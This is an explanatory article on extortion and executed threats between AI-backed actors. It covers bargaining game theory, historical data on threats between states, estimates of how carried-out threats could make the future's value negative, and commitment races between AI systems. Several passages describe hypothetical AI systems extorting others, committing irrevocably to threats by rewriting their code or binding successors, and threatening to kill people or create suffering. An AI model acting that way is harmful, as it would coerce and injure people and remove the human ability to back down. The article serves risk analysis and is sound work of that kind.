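# Executed threats and extortion between AI-backed actors

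## Threats, extortion and why they are sometimes carried out

Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening harm that one would otherwise have no reason to do. Strategists and game theorists began to analyse it closely around 1960, largely with Cold War diplomacy in mind. AI safety researchers have since taken it up, because advanced AI systems may come to bargain for people, companies and governments, and may be able to commit to a threat more firmly than a human negotiator can. These researchers worry most about threats that fail, where the target refuses and the threatener does the harm anyway, so nobody gets what they wanted. Between very powerful actors that harm could be enormous, and it could happen even if humanity had already avoided both extinction and a takeover by AI.

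An *AI-backed actor* is a person, group, state or AI system for which advanced AI plans or conducts the bargaining. The *threatener* makes a threat, and the *target* is the party it demands something from. In an *executed threat*, the threatener inflicts the threatened harm because the target did not concede.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives a commercial example. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he retreats from the local market. If the agent refuses, Alice may carry out the threat, wasting her money and harming Bob. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a more serious case. An AI system that controls important financial resources gives other AI systems a reason to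 extort it, and if it has learned to care about what humans want, the most effective threat against it might be to kill people.

### Extortion and trade

Not every threat is extortion. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) shaped the field, separated deterrent threats, which aim to stop someone from acting, from compellent threats, which aim to make someone give something up or change course. A country that promises to fight back if a neighbour invades is making a deterrent threat, and few people would call that extortion. Extortion is usually compellent, and what distinguishes it is that the threatener has no independent reason to do the harm.

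That definition needs a baseline, and Baumann tries to supply one in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. He compares each outcome with a default, roughly what a party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own aims. In trade, both parties change what they do and end up better off than under the default. In extortion, one party threatens to leave the other worse off than under the default unless the other gives it resources, and carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but it is a response to the other party's harmful conduct.

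Once a threat has been made, extortion has the same payoff structure as trade. In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She demands $1,000. Not pressing the button saves Bob $10,000 and Alice $500. Any payment from Bob of less than $10,000 therefore leaves both of them better off than if she presses it, much as any price between a seller's minimum and a buyer's maximum leaves both better off than no sale. Economists call a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off a *Pareto improvement*. Bob's payment is a Pareto improvement over Alice pressing the button but, unlike a trade, it is not an improvement over a world in which she never made the threat.

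A merchant known to bargain successfully also attracts more merchants, whereas a target known to pay attracts more extortionists, so paying $1,000 can end up costing well over $1,000. Baumann thinks this may explain why so many people feel strongly that one should never give in. It also explains public policies against paying ransom, though these are hard to keep. The G8 countries signed a commitment not to pay terrorists for hostages, but by his account only the United States and the United Kingdom stick to it.

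People also prepare differently for trade and extortion. Someone who expects to trade looks for partners, while someone who expects extortion may build up means of retaliation, form alliances against threateners, or hold wealth in forms that are useless to a thief, such as knowledge. These defenses use resources even if no threat ever comes.

The boundary is still blurred. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency counts as extortion under Baumann's definition, because an egoist would by default walk past. He suggests that most people accept such laws because the average person gains from living under them but loses from living among extortionists. Philosophers and economists disagree about where the baseline lies, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to outlaw threats or refuse them on principle.

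### A worked example

Suppose A demands 10 from B, in a unit they both value. If B concedes, A gains 10 and B loses 10. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A loses 2 and B loses 50.

| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B concedes | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| B refuses, A backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses, A carries out the threat | −2 | −50 | −52 |

Once B has refused, A loses 2 by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it. If A is not bound to carry it out and these are the only stakes, A drops it. B can foresee this and refuses. A can foresee the refusal, so A has no reason to make the threat.

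Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), which he first gave as a lecture in 1959, describes a game of this kind, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. Ellsberg observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off or is irrational, so the threatener's whole problem is to make the threat plausible enough. Such a threat is usually called *credible*, meaning that the target has good reason to believe that refusal will bring the harm.

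Now suppose A binds itself in advance to carry out the threat whenever B refuses. This is a *credible commitment* if others can verify it or have good reason to believe it. If *p* is the probability that B concedes, A expects to gain 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/6. At a probability of one half, A expects to gain 4 and B expects to lose 30 (half of 10 plus half of 50). On average, the threat therefore benefits A even though it destroys 26 units of value.

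B's decision depends on a different probability, the chance that A carries out the threat. If B refuses, it loses 50 if A carries out the threat and nothing if A does not. If B concedes, it loses 10. B does better to concede if it thinks the chance of execution is above 1 in 5, so A does not need to convince B that the harm is probable.

The harm to B, 50, does not enter A's calculation. If A could threaten a harm of 500 with the same loss to itself, A's break-even point would stay at 1/6, while the risk at which B prefers to concede would fall from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50. A threatener who can inflict large harms while losing little therefore has a reason to choose harms far out of proportion to the demand. This fits Baumann's rules of thumb in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. He argues that extortion works well when the threatener can gain much more than it can lose, when the target can gain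 little by refusing compared with what it risks, and when the harm falls far more heavily on the target than on the threatener. In the example, A can win five times what it can lose, B risks a further 40 to save 10, and the harm to B is 25 times A's loss.

Baumann also considers retaliation, giving Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500, and costs Bob $11,000. To break even on a $1,000 demand, she now needs a five in seven chance that Bob will concede, up from one in three. Retaliation therefore gives Bob some protection, but a threat that is carried out destroys more money than before.

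### Why the harm happens anyway

In the simple version of the example, the threat is never carried out. A makes no threat if it knows that B will refuse, and B concedes if it knows that A has bound itself to follow through. A threat is carried out only when the situation differs from this simple version in some way.

Political scientists have met the same puzzle in the study of war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies this reasoning to AI rivalry, gives the example of a strong state with an 80% chance of defeating a weaker rival. If both can foresee the odds, they would do better to split the disputed goods roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the destruction of a war. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such settlements exist under very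 broad conditions, and that essentially only two mechanisms can explain why rational leaders fail to reach them. One is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is that states sometimes cannot commit to keeping a deal.

Private information can lead to a threat being carried out even when both parties act sensibly on what they know. Suppose, in the example, that A really has bound itself, but only half of the parties it might face believe this, while the other half think it is bluffing. A cannot tell which kind of B it faces. It makes the threat, expecting to gain 4, and half of the time has to inflict the harm. The parties cannot solve this by simply telling each other the truth. A B that would give in has reason to pose as stubborn, and an A that is bluffing has reason to claim that it is bound, so neither claim is very credible.

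Extortion requires two kinds of commitment that are easy to confuse. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that coercion needs both a credible threat if the target refuses and a credible assurance of restraint if it gives in. An extortionist can have trouble giving that assurance for the reason Fearon describes, which is that a party cannot bind itself to peace. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A will take the 10 and do the harm of 50 anyway. Conceding then costs B 35 on average, so B should hold out unless it thinks the probability that refusal brings the harm is above 0.7. Powell (2006) extended Fearon's account by arguing that disputes over indivisible goods, which look like a separate cause of war, are also commitment problems.

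Commitment can also play nearly the opposite role. A can bind itself to carry out the harm, which makes the threat worth making. After a refusal, many deals would still be better for both sides than execution, since B would rather hand over anything up to 50 than suffer the harm, and A would rather lose anything up to 2 than inflict it. But an A that has irrevocably bound itself cannot accept any of these deals. Ellsberg listed four ways in which a threatener can make its threat plausible. It can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational or, as with Hitler, actually be irrational. All four work by making execution more likely or making it seem so. When they fail to persuade, a threatener that bound itself irrevocably has to carry out the threat at a loss. If B has meanwhile bound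 itself to refuse, and neither learned of the other's binding in time, the harm follows with no further decision by anyone.

Reputation can give a threatener reason to carry out a threat even if it has not bound itself to do so. If A loses 2 by doing the harm but gains 3 in later dealings from a reputation for ruthlessness, A will do it. Reputation can also discourage execution, since an actor known for carrying out threats will find fewer partners for honest trade. Baumann expects in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that reputation hurts the threatener in most cases, though he is far from sure. Targets also have reputations to protect. If conceding to A brings one more demand of the same size, which B would also meet, B loses 20 in total by conceding and should hold out until the risk of execution passes 2 in 5. Concern for reputation on both sides can then lead to the worst outcome, in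 which B refuses to avoid looking weak and A carries out the threat so that it isn't seen as a bluffer.

Some other threats are carried out because the threatener misjudged the target. If A puts the chance of concession at one half when it is really one in ten, it will make a threat that loses it 0.8 on average and will have to carry it out nine times in ten. Several threateners may also press the same target at once. Baumann calls this a threat auction and notes that some of the threats are likely to be carried out if the target cannot satisfy everyone. He doubts that threateners would gain from such auctions, because a target facing many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

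### The record between states

The best systematic evidence on how often coercion works comes from international relations. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded a material change in the status quo from another and threatened military force. The target complied in full in 87 (41.4%). Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann later applied a stricter test to the same data in *Standoffs*, a study of nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. By that test, the success rate was a little over 30%. The two figures count multi-state threats differently, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a fair number of targets complied after the challenger had already used some force.

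In simple comparisons without controls, stronger challengers succeeded less often. Threats succeeded 36.2% of the time when the challenger spent more on its military than the target did, and 59.6% of the time when it did not. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded in 18.2% of cases against targets without them, compared with 45.8% of all other cases. Sechser's explanation, which fits the logic of reputation, is that a target stands firm against a powerful state because yielding would give it more reason to fear the next demand. When Sechser and Fuhrmann added controls, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. The rates also depend on how researchers classify cases. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, while *Standoffs* reports 20% for nuclear-armed challengers.

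Half of threats succeeded when challengers backed them with mobilisations or other shows of force, compared with one in eight when they did not. That fits the idea that costly actions make a threat credible, though states may mobilise mainly when they already expect to win. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue the compellent threats of American presidents since 1970. It reports results that cast doubt on several standard theories, including those about costly signals, reputation and assurances.

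Sechser recorded whether the challenger used violent force at any point in an episode, but he gives no overall share of threats carried out. Counting the episodes with force would not quite show how often states carry out threats that fail, because some of that force was a limited signal that came before the target complied, and some of it took the disputed object directly. When Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, for example, the American-led coalition drove it out and got what it had demanded, rather than punishing the refusal with nothing to gain. Other threats lapsed, as when Iran's revolutionary government rejected American demands to release the embassy hostages in 1979. The data also include threats that were never sincere attempts to get a concession, such as bluffs, and ultimatums that a government issued as a pretext for a war it had already chosen.

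These numbers are a weak guide for AI-backed actors. Sechser left out threats by or against rebel groups, terrorists and other non-state actors, threats between states already at war, and implicit demands. The remaining cases are a selected sample even of disputes between states, because governments tend to make threats when they think they might work, and a target that gives way before anyone threatens it doesn't appear in the data.

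In most of these cases, the party making the threat also stood to lose a lot by carrying it out. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear punishment is rarely credible for coercion because the coercer would lose far more than is at stake. An actor that could do grave damage at little loss to itself, like A with its cost of 2, would not face that restraint. Sechser also notes that few compellent threats carry an explicit deadline, because leaders prefer flexibility in a crisis. That flexibility lets them drop a threat that has failed. An AI-backed actor that had irreversibly bound itself to a threat could not drop it. Sechser's episodes average about two and a half a year worldwide. AI systems that bargain continuously could make far more threats, so even a small rate of failure would leave many to be carried out.

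## How a small share of carried-out threats could cancel the value of the future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* describes what humanity loses by leaving the resources of space unused. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and with advanced technology that energy could support an enormous number of worthwhile lives. Every delay in settling space therefore means that fewer of those lives are ever lived. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should still care more about safety than speed, because extinction would waste all of the available resources, while a delay wastes only a small part of them.

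A civilisation could also survive, settle space and then make bad use of the resources there. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, examines this possibility in his series *Better Futures* (2025). He compares each future with a "best feasible future", which is roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, and calls a future mostly great if it has at least half of that value. Extinction counts as zero, and a universe full of suffering is worth less than zero. Executed threats matter so much in this argument because they are one way the future could become worse than extinction.

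### Trade between groups with different values

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the series by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (August 2025), is about how people might reach a mostly great future. They doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best, even with superintelligent advisers, and they put more hope in trade between people who disagree about morality. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

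Such deals could be very large. Suppose most people want a flourishing society of a fairly familiar kind, while a small group wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes the same resources can serve two groups at once. For example, if one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they can build a society whose members have both.

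Considerations like these led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives. He had thought it was less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%.

AI could remove some obstacles to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts and that negotiation would cost very little compared with the gains. But an actor that can bind itself to a trade can probably bind itself to a threat as well. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she would use for things he doesn't value at all. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a summary of their essay, adds that a group might change its own values so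 that it produces what others hate unless they pay. The group would then no longer lose by carrying out its threats.

### The arithmetic

In a footnote to the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that 1% of all resources goes into executed threats, and that the threateners use those resources in the worst way available. If good and bad things weigh equally, the value of the future falls by 2 percentage points. If bad things weigh 100 times as much as good things, the future is worse than nothing.

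To generalise this, let *f* be the share of resources that goes into executed threats. Let *w* be the weight of the harm, meaning the harm that one unit of resources does in a threatener's hands, divided by the good it could have done. If everyone else puts the remaining resources to the best possible use, the value of the future, as a fraction of the best feasible one, is

(1 − *f*) − *wf*

The share *f* appears twice because those resources no longer do any good and also do harm. The future's net value is zero when the weight *w* equals (1 − *f*)/*f*, which is 99 for a share of 1%.

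| Weight of harm (*w*) | Value if *f* = 0.1% | Value if *f* = 1% | Value if *f* = 10% | Share at which the value is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 89% | −10% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 89.9% | −1% | −910% | 0.99% |

The weight *w* can be high for moral or practical reasons. Someone may think that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness, or suffering may take fewer resources to produce. The two factors multiply, so if suffering matters ten times as much, and a threatener can produce ten times as much suffering as happiness with the same resources, *w* is 100.

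In draft work, MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty about which moral view is right, bad things such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things such as happiness. At those weights, if good and bad things took equal resources to produce, using 1% of resources to carry out threats would reduce the future's value by 5 to 11%. This would be a very large loss, but most of the value would remain.

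The result is worse if the rest of the future is less than ideal, as MacAskill expects. If everyone else's resources achieve only 10% of the good they could, the total good is 9.9% of the maximum, and the break-even weight drops from 99 to 9.9. At 5%, it drops to about 5, which is within MacAskill's range for the weight of suffering. He does not draw this conclusion himself, and the comparison is rough because his 5–10% figure is an average over very different futures, and he sets aside risks of astronomical suffering when he discusses it.

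Nobody knows whether threats on this scale will happen. If *p* is the probability that they do, the expected value of the future is 1 − *pf*(1 + *w*). With a 10% chance of losing 1% of resources to executed threats, and a weight of 100, the expected value is 89.9% of the maximum. The break-even weight rises to 999.

The same 1% average could also come from a 1 in 20 chance that executed threats use up 20% of all resources. Nineteen futures in twenty would then be ideal. With a weight of 100, the remaining one would have −19.2 times the value of the best future, which brings the expected value just below zero. This version may be closer to what Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind than a steady 1%. They mostly imagine bargaining over claims to resources that nobody has reached yet, before anyone has settled much of space. A single failed negotiation could then commit a large share of the future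 at once.

### Creating harm and withholding good

Instead of threatening to create something Bob hates, Alice could threaten to destroy something he values, to stop doing something he values, or to withhold something good that she could easily produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats because they think a threat to cause harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources.

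Under the formula, if Alice withholds 1% of all resources from good uses, the future loses at most 1% of its value, but if she uses that 1% to create harm with a weight of 100, the future loses 101%. Neither withholding good things nor destroying them can take the future's value below zero. Some threats to withhold are ordinary trade by Baumann's baseline, since Alice might never have produced the good thing for free.

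The claim about leverage is less convincing for destruction. Destroying something often takes far fewer resources than building it. An actor that can destroy 200 units of good with one unit of resources can threaten more damage than one that creates harm with a weight of 100. Such an actor could destroy all the value of the future, but destruction alone couldn't make that value negative. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves add the qualification that people today have much less legal recourse against someone who threatens to withhold a large benefit.

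### Which moral views are sensitive to threats

In the formula, value is *linear* in resources, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. On a linear view with equal weights, executed threats on 1% of resources are a minor problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a bigger obstacle in trade. If two groups each want only to maximize a different thing, they have little to offer each other.

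Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a wonderful society confined to the solar system. Many people reject this conclusion. One way to avoid it is to hold that value is *bounded*, so that extra good things add less and less as the total approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, little changes in practice, because humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of the total and value is almost linear over such a small range. The ceiling makes a significant difference only if it applies to the value humanity adds.

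A bounded view also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. *Joint* aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling to the result. *Separate* aggregation applies one limit to the good and another (if there is one) to the bad, and then adds the two. MacAskill and Moorhouse think separate aggregation is more natural, and it is extremely sensitive to harm.

Suppose that a flourishing society around one star gets halfway to the ceiling on good value, and that an equally bad society around one star gets halfway to a matching floor on bad value. If civilisation spreads to all 10²² stars within reach and everything goes well except around one of them, the good is almost at the ceiling, but the bad around that one star cancels about half of it. Bad outcomes at one star in 10²² are therefore enough to stop the future from being mostly great. If executed threats used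 1% of resources, they would use 10²⁰ stars.

To compare the views, suppose the good produced around *x* stars has a value of *x*/(1 + *x*), so that one star gives a half and a very large number gives almost 1. Without threats, the future has a value of 1, or almost 1, on every view in the table. With executed threats on 1% of resources, the values are as follows.

| Moral view | Value if *w* = 1 | Value if *w* = 100 |
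|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Ceiling and floor, joint aggregation | almost 1 | almost −1 |
| Ceiling and floor, separate aggregation | about 0 | about 0 |
| Ceiling but no floor, separate aggregation | about −10²⁰ | about −10²² |

With joint aggregation, executed threats do almost no damage until the weight gets very close to 99. The future's value then collapses, because a small change in the balance between good and bad moves it from one extreme to the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse count this sudden reversal as a reason to doubt such views. With separate aggregation and a floor, the weight hardly matters, because 10²⁰ bad stars reach the floor even at equal weights and cancel out the good. Without a floor, the harm keeps adding up long after the good has stopped, so no success elsewhere can compensate for it.

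*Negative-leaning* views hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, so they have a high *w* by definition. Most of them belong in the right-hand column, however they add up value.

If executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a mostly great future is likely in only one of these cases, where value is bounded, good and bad combine jointly, and the bad doesn't weigh much more than the good. If something prevented such threats, trade would lead to a mostly great future on all the bounded views, and that outcome would remain doubtful only on the linear ones.

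A familiar argument for spreading power widely is that when more groups hold power, it is more likely that at least one of them has good values and can trade for what it cares about. The risk of carried-out threats complicates this argument, because more groups can also mean more that make threats. In the comments on the summary, Moorhouse pointed out that people who see diminishing returns in good things will usually be more sensitive to bad things, and that the expected amount of bad might also grow with the number of actors.

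### Losses when nobody carries out a threat

Extortion can take away most of the future's value even if every target gives in and no one carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others. If so, resources will flow from them to people without those scruples.

Suppose a group with good values holds 10% of all resources and faces 20 successive demands, each for a tenth of what it has left. If it concedes every time, it ends up with 1.2% of all resources. If value is linear in resources and the threateners spend their gains on things of no value, the group's contribution to the future drops from 10% of the maximum to 1.2%. Executed threats on 1% of resources would reduce the future's value by about as much if the harm had a weight of 8.

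A group that gives everything away under threat contributes nothing, but its concessions don't create any suffering. The loss from conceding therefore has a limit, while the loss from executed threats does not. Always conceding invites more demands, as paying ransoms does, though this limit might make it look like the safer policy to anyone who gives suffering a high weight.

People who are easily satisfied are especially vulnerable to extortion. If a good society around one star achieves half of what someone wants, that person can give up 99% of a large holding and hardly notice. But if they aggregate good and bad separately, they may regard a bad society around even one star as a disaster. They would then lose very little by giving in and could lose a great deal by refusing, which makes them the best kind of target by Baumann's rules of thumb.

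### How much depends on the assumptions

Moorhouse and MacAskill assume the figure of 1% and do not claim to have estimated it. The earlier example of A and B gives a rough idea of what reaching 1% would involve. A demands 10, loses 2 if it carries out the threat, and does 50 of harm, so the weight is 25. Suppose all threats were like this one and half of the targets refused. For 1% of the world's resources to go into executed threats, threateners would have to demand 10% of all resources and stake 2% on those demands. The future would keep 74% of its value, minus any loss from the transfer of another 5% of resources to threateners. If only one target in ten refused, threateners would have to demand half of all resources to reach the same 1%.

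This is extortion on a huge scale, and neither the record of threats between states nor the fairly modest role of threats in most people's lives shows that it is likely. It is easier to imagine in a single negotiation over who gets which galaxies. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. Partly for that reason, he suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, though he says he is far from certain.

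The weight *w* is just as uncertain, and there are reasons to expect both higher and lower values. Threateners look for harms that frighten the target a lot but take few resources to inflict, so executed threats should be worse than a random sample of the bad things people do with resources. However, what frightens the target may not be bad. If Alice threatens to deface a billion statues of Bob's god, Bob may be horrified although nobody would suffer. On most moral views, carrying out that threat would waste the resources and do little further damage, so *w* would be close to zero. The argument therefore depends on threats to do things that really are terrible. Causing suffering is the obvious candidate, because so many moral views condemn it.

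Someone unsure about the weight might take an average, but a small chance of a very high weight then dominates the result. A 99% credence in a weight of 1 and a 1% credence in a weight of 10,000 give an average of about 101, which is enough to make the future negative when *f* is 1%. This average assumes that the best feasible future is worth the same amount on both views, and philosophers have no agreed way to compare the stakes across moral views.

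MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one to show how much the method of comparing moral views matters. The cautious plan almost guarantees a good but limited future. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Under one method, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction, while under another it is far better than the cautious plan. Whether executed threats would give the future negative expected value can also depend on which method is used.

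Moorhouse and MacAskill write in their essay that they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". Little public writing on threats exists, partly because people worry that spreading ideas about threats will make them more likely. They also leave out decision theory, although they think some decision theories make the people who follow them easier to threaten.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether greater intelligence would stop people from being overconfident in their moral views. One of the series' authors replied that blackmail could still be a problem because, even if there are right moral views to find, many people might not act on them. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, another reader suggested that the future's expected value should be neutral, because later generations will differ so much from people today. Moorhouse answered that the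 series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill didn't think such futures were negligible or very unlikely.

A third reader used the threat argument against the aim of the series. He argued that if threats and other obstacles make the best futures so hard to reach, it may be wiser to improve society steadily than to aim for a narrow target and probably miss it. This is a serious objection to aiming for the very best future, but not a reason to worry less about threats, which could ruin a modestly good future as easily as a near-perfect one.

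Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats even if doing so requires significant sacrifices, though they doubt that a legal system could prevent them reliably. The formula suggests that eliminating executed threats would be worth giving up as much as *f*(1 + *w*) of the future's value. With *f* at 1%, that is 2% if good and bad weigh equally and 11% if the bad weighs ten times as much. Both figures apply even if the future would be better than nothing overall.

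## Commitment races between AI systems

Threats on the scale that worries Moorhouse and MacAskill would need actors that can make very firm commitments. Advanced AI may make this much easier, and it may also give those actors a reason to hurry. In a *commitment race*, each party gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. If two parties do this at about the same time and their commitments clash, both may have to carry out threats that neither wanted to execute.

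### New ways to make a commitment

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, distinguishes between making a binding commitment and convincing others that it is binding, and AI could help with both.

The simplest way for an AI system to commit to carrying out its threats is to change its code, or have its developer change it. A person who wants to be merciless has to overcome their own second thoughts, but an AI system changed in this way could carry out its threats without hesitating. To convince anyone else, it would also have to show them the code and prove that it is running that version.

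An AI system could also hand the negotiation to a successor. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, suggests in its April 2026 research agenda that AIs might deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Or both parties could submit programs that read each other before acting, an arrangement game theorists call a program game.

A threatener could also commit itself with a *smart contract*, a program on a shared network such as Ethereum that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Neither party can stop the program once it is running. The threatener could deposit a large sum that it loses if it backs down, a digital version of the forfeit Ellsberg described.

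Of these methods, only smart contracts are in everyday use in 2026, and even they can be less binding than they seem. ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) describes a contract that forwards every request to a second program, which the owner can replace. An investor can't tell from the code what the contract will do later, because the owner can swap in a version that lets the owner take the money. Smart contracts also control only what is on the network, so they can confiscate a deposit but cannot make anyone launch a missile.

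The other methods are only partly available. Developers often change their AI systems, and some publish them for anyone to inspect. But people cannot yet reliably predict how a large neural network will behave in a crisis by inspecting it, and a language model can depart from its written instructions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

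### The same ability serves cooperation and threats

Commitments can solve problems that good intentions cannot. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If one player commits to cooperate unconditionally, the other defects and gets 5.

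A conditional commitment works better. If each player binds itself to cooperate only if the other has made the same commitment, both get 3, and a player who drops out gets at most 1. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives a human example. Some American states have agreed to award all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have agreed to do the same.

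A binding threat is a conditional commitment, like a binding promise to cooperate, but it commits an actor to harm the target if the target refuses a demand. A general technology for making promises binding would therefore very likely make threats binding too.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use". An AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it, which people and organisations can't reliably do. But a ransomware gang would also benefit if it could credibly commit to restoring its victims' data once they pay. AI-controlled weapons could let actors attach threats to much more complicated demands, but the weapons could also carry out a threat by mistake, for example after a false alarm on a nuclear submarine.

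Actors will want the ability to make commitments anyway, because using it carefully generally makes them more powerful. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore hopes to advance cooperative kinds of commitment faster than other kinds.

### Why committing first pays

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this ability could lead AI systems into a race. His argument is informal, with no model or proof, and he described his claims as strong but "weakly held". The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether its present options are bad by accident or because someone made them bad on purpose.

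Kokotajlo calls agents like this cowards because they give in to credible threats unless concern for their reputation outweighs the threat, and bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the target to give in without retaliating.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are dividing a resource, and each can claim either 40% or 60% of it. If both claim 40%, they share the remainder equally. If both claim 60%, they fight and destroy the resource. The table shows what A and B get, in that order.

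| | B claims 40% | B claims 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A claims 40% | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A claims 60% | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If A commits to claiming 60% and B finds out before making its own commitment, B can have 40% or nothing, so it takes 40%. A gets more than an equal share only because it committed first. B could have done the same to A, so each has a reason to commit before the other does.

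Which agent counts as "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it makes its own choice, not on clock time. Suppose A locks in its claim on Monday, B locks in its own on Wednesday, and neither hears about the other until Friday. A gains nothing from committing earlier, because B chose without knowing about it. Now suppose instead that B studies A's code on Monday and sees that A is certain to lock in 60% on Friday. B is already in the weaker position, although neither agent has committed to anything yet.

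Learning about a rival can therefore be a disadvantage. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is especially strong in *acausal* bargaining, in which parties that may never be in contact reason about each other's decisions, perhaps by running simulations. Others can then observe an agent's thinking and act on it, so the agent cannot bluff and has a reason to commit before thinking for long.

Agents that commit in haste make worse commitments because they know less about the others involved. Before binding itself permanently, an agent would like to know who else it will have to deal with, what they want and what they consider reasonable. But the longer it spends finding out, the more likely it is to discover a rival's commitment and have to give way. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or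 let the pot grow. Both would gain from waiting, but each would like to stop just before the other does, and by the standard analysis the first player stops immediately. AI systems in a commitment race could similarly bind themselves when they know least.

Kokotajlo also describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

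### Two claims of 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same. A change to a successor's instructions may stay invisible until someone checks, whereas a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window does it in plain sight.

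Racing makes this kind of accident more likely. Suppose each AI locks in its demand at a random moment within a ten-hour period, and verifying the other's demand takes an hour. An AI that verifies the other's demand before locking in its own settles for 40% instead. They clash if the two moments fall within an hour of each other, which has a probability of 19%. If the race shortens the period to two hours, the probability rises to 75%.

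An AI may also knowingly take the risk. If *q* is the probability that B claims 60%, A expects 60(1 − *q*) from claiming 60% and 50 − 10*q* from claiming 40%. The higher claim is better whenever *q* is below 1 in 5. If both AIs think the other has only a 1 in 10 chance of claiming 60%, both claim 60%, expecting 54 instead of 49, and both get nothing.

Anthony DiGiovanni makes this point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He is responding to people who think that very intelligent agents wouldn't fight because fighting is wasteful. The risk can be worth taking even if the AIs estimate each other correctly. The game above has an equilibrium, where neither AI can do better by changing its behaviour, in which each claims 60% one time in five, so they fight in 4% of cases.

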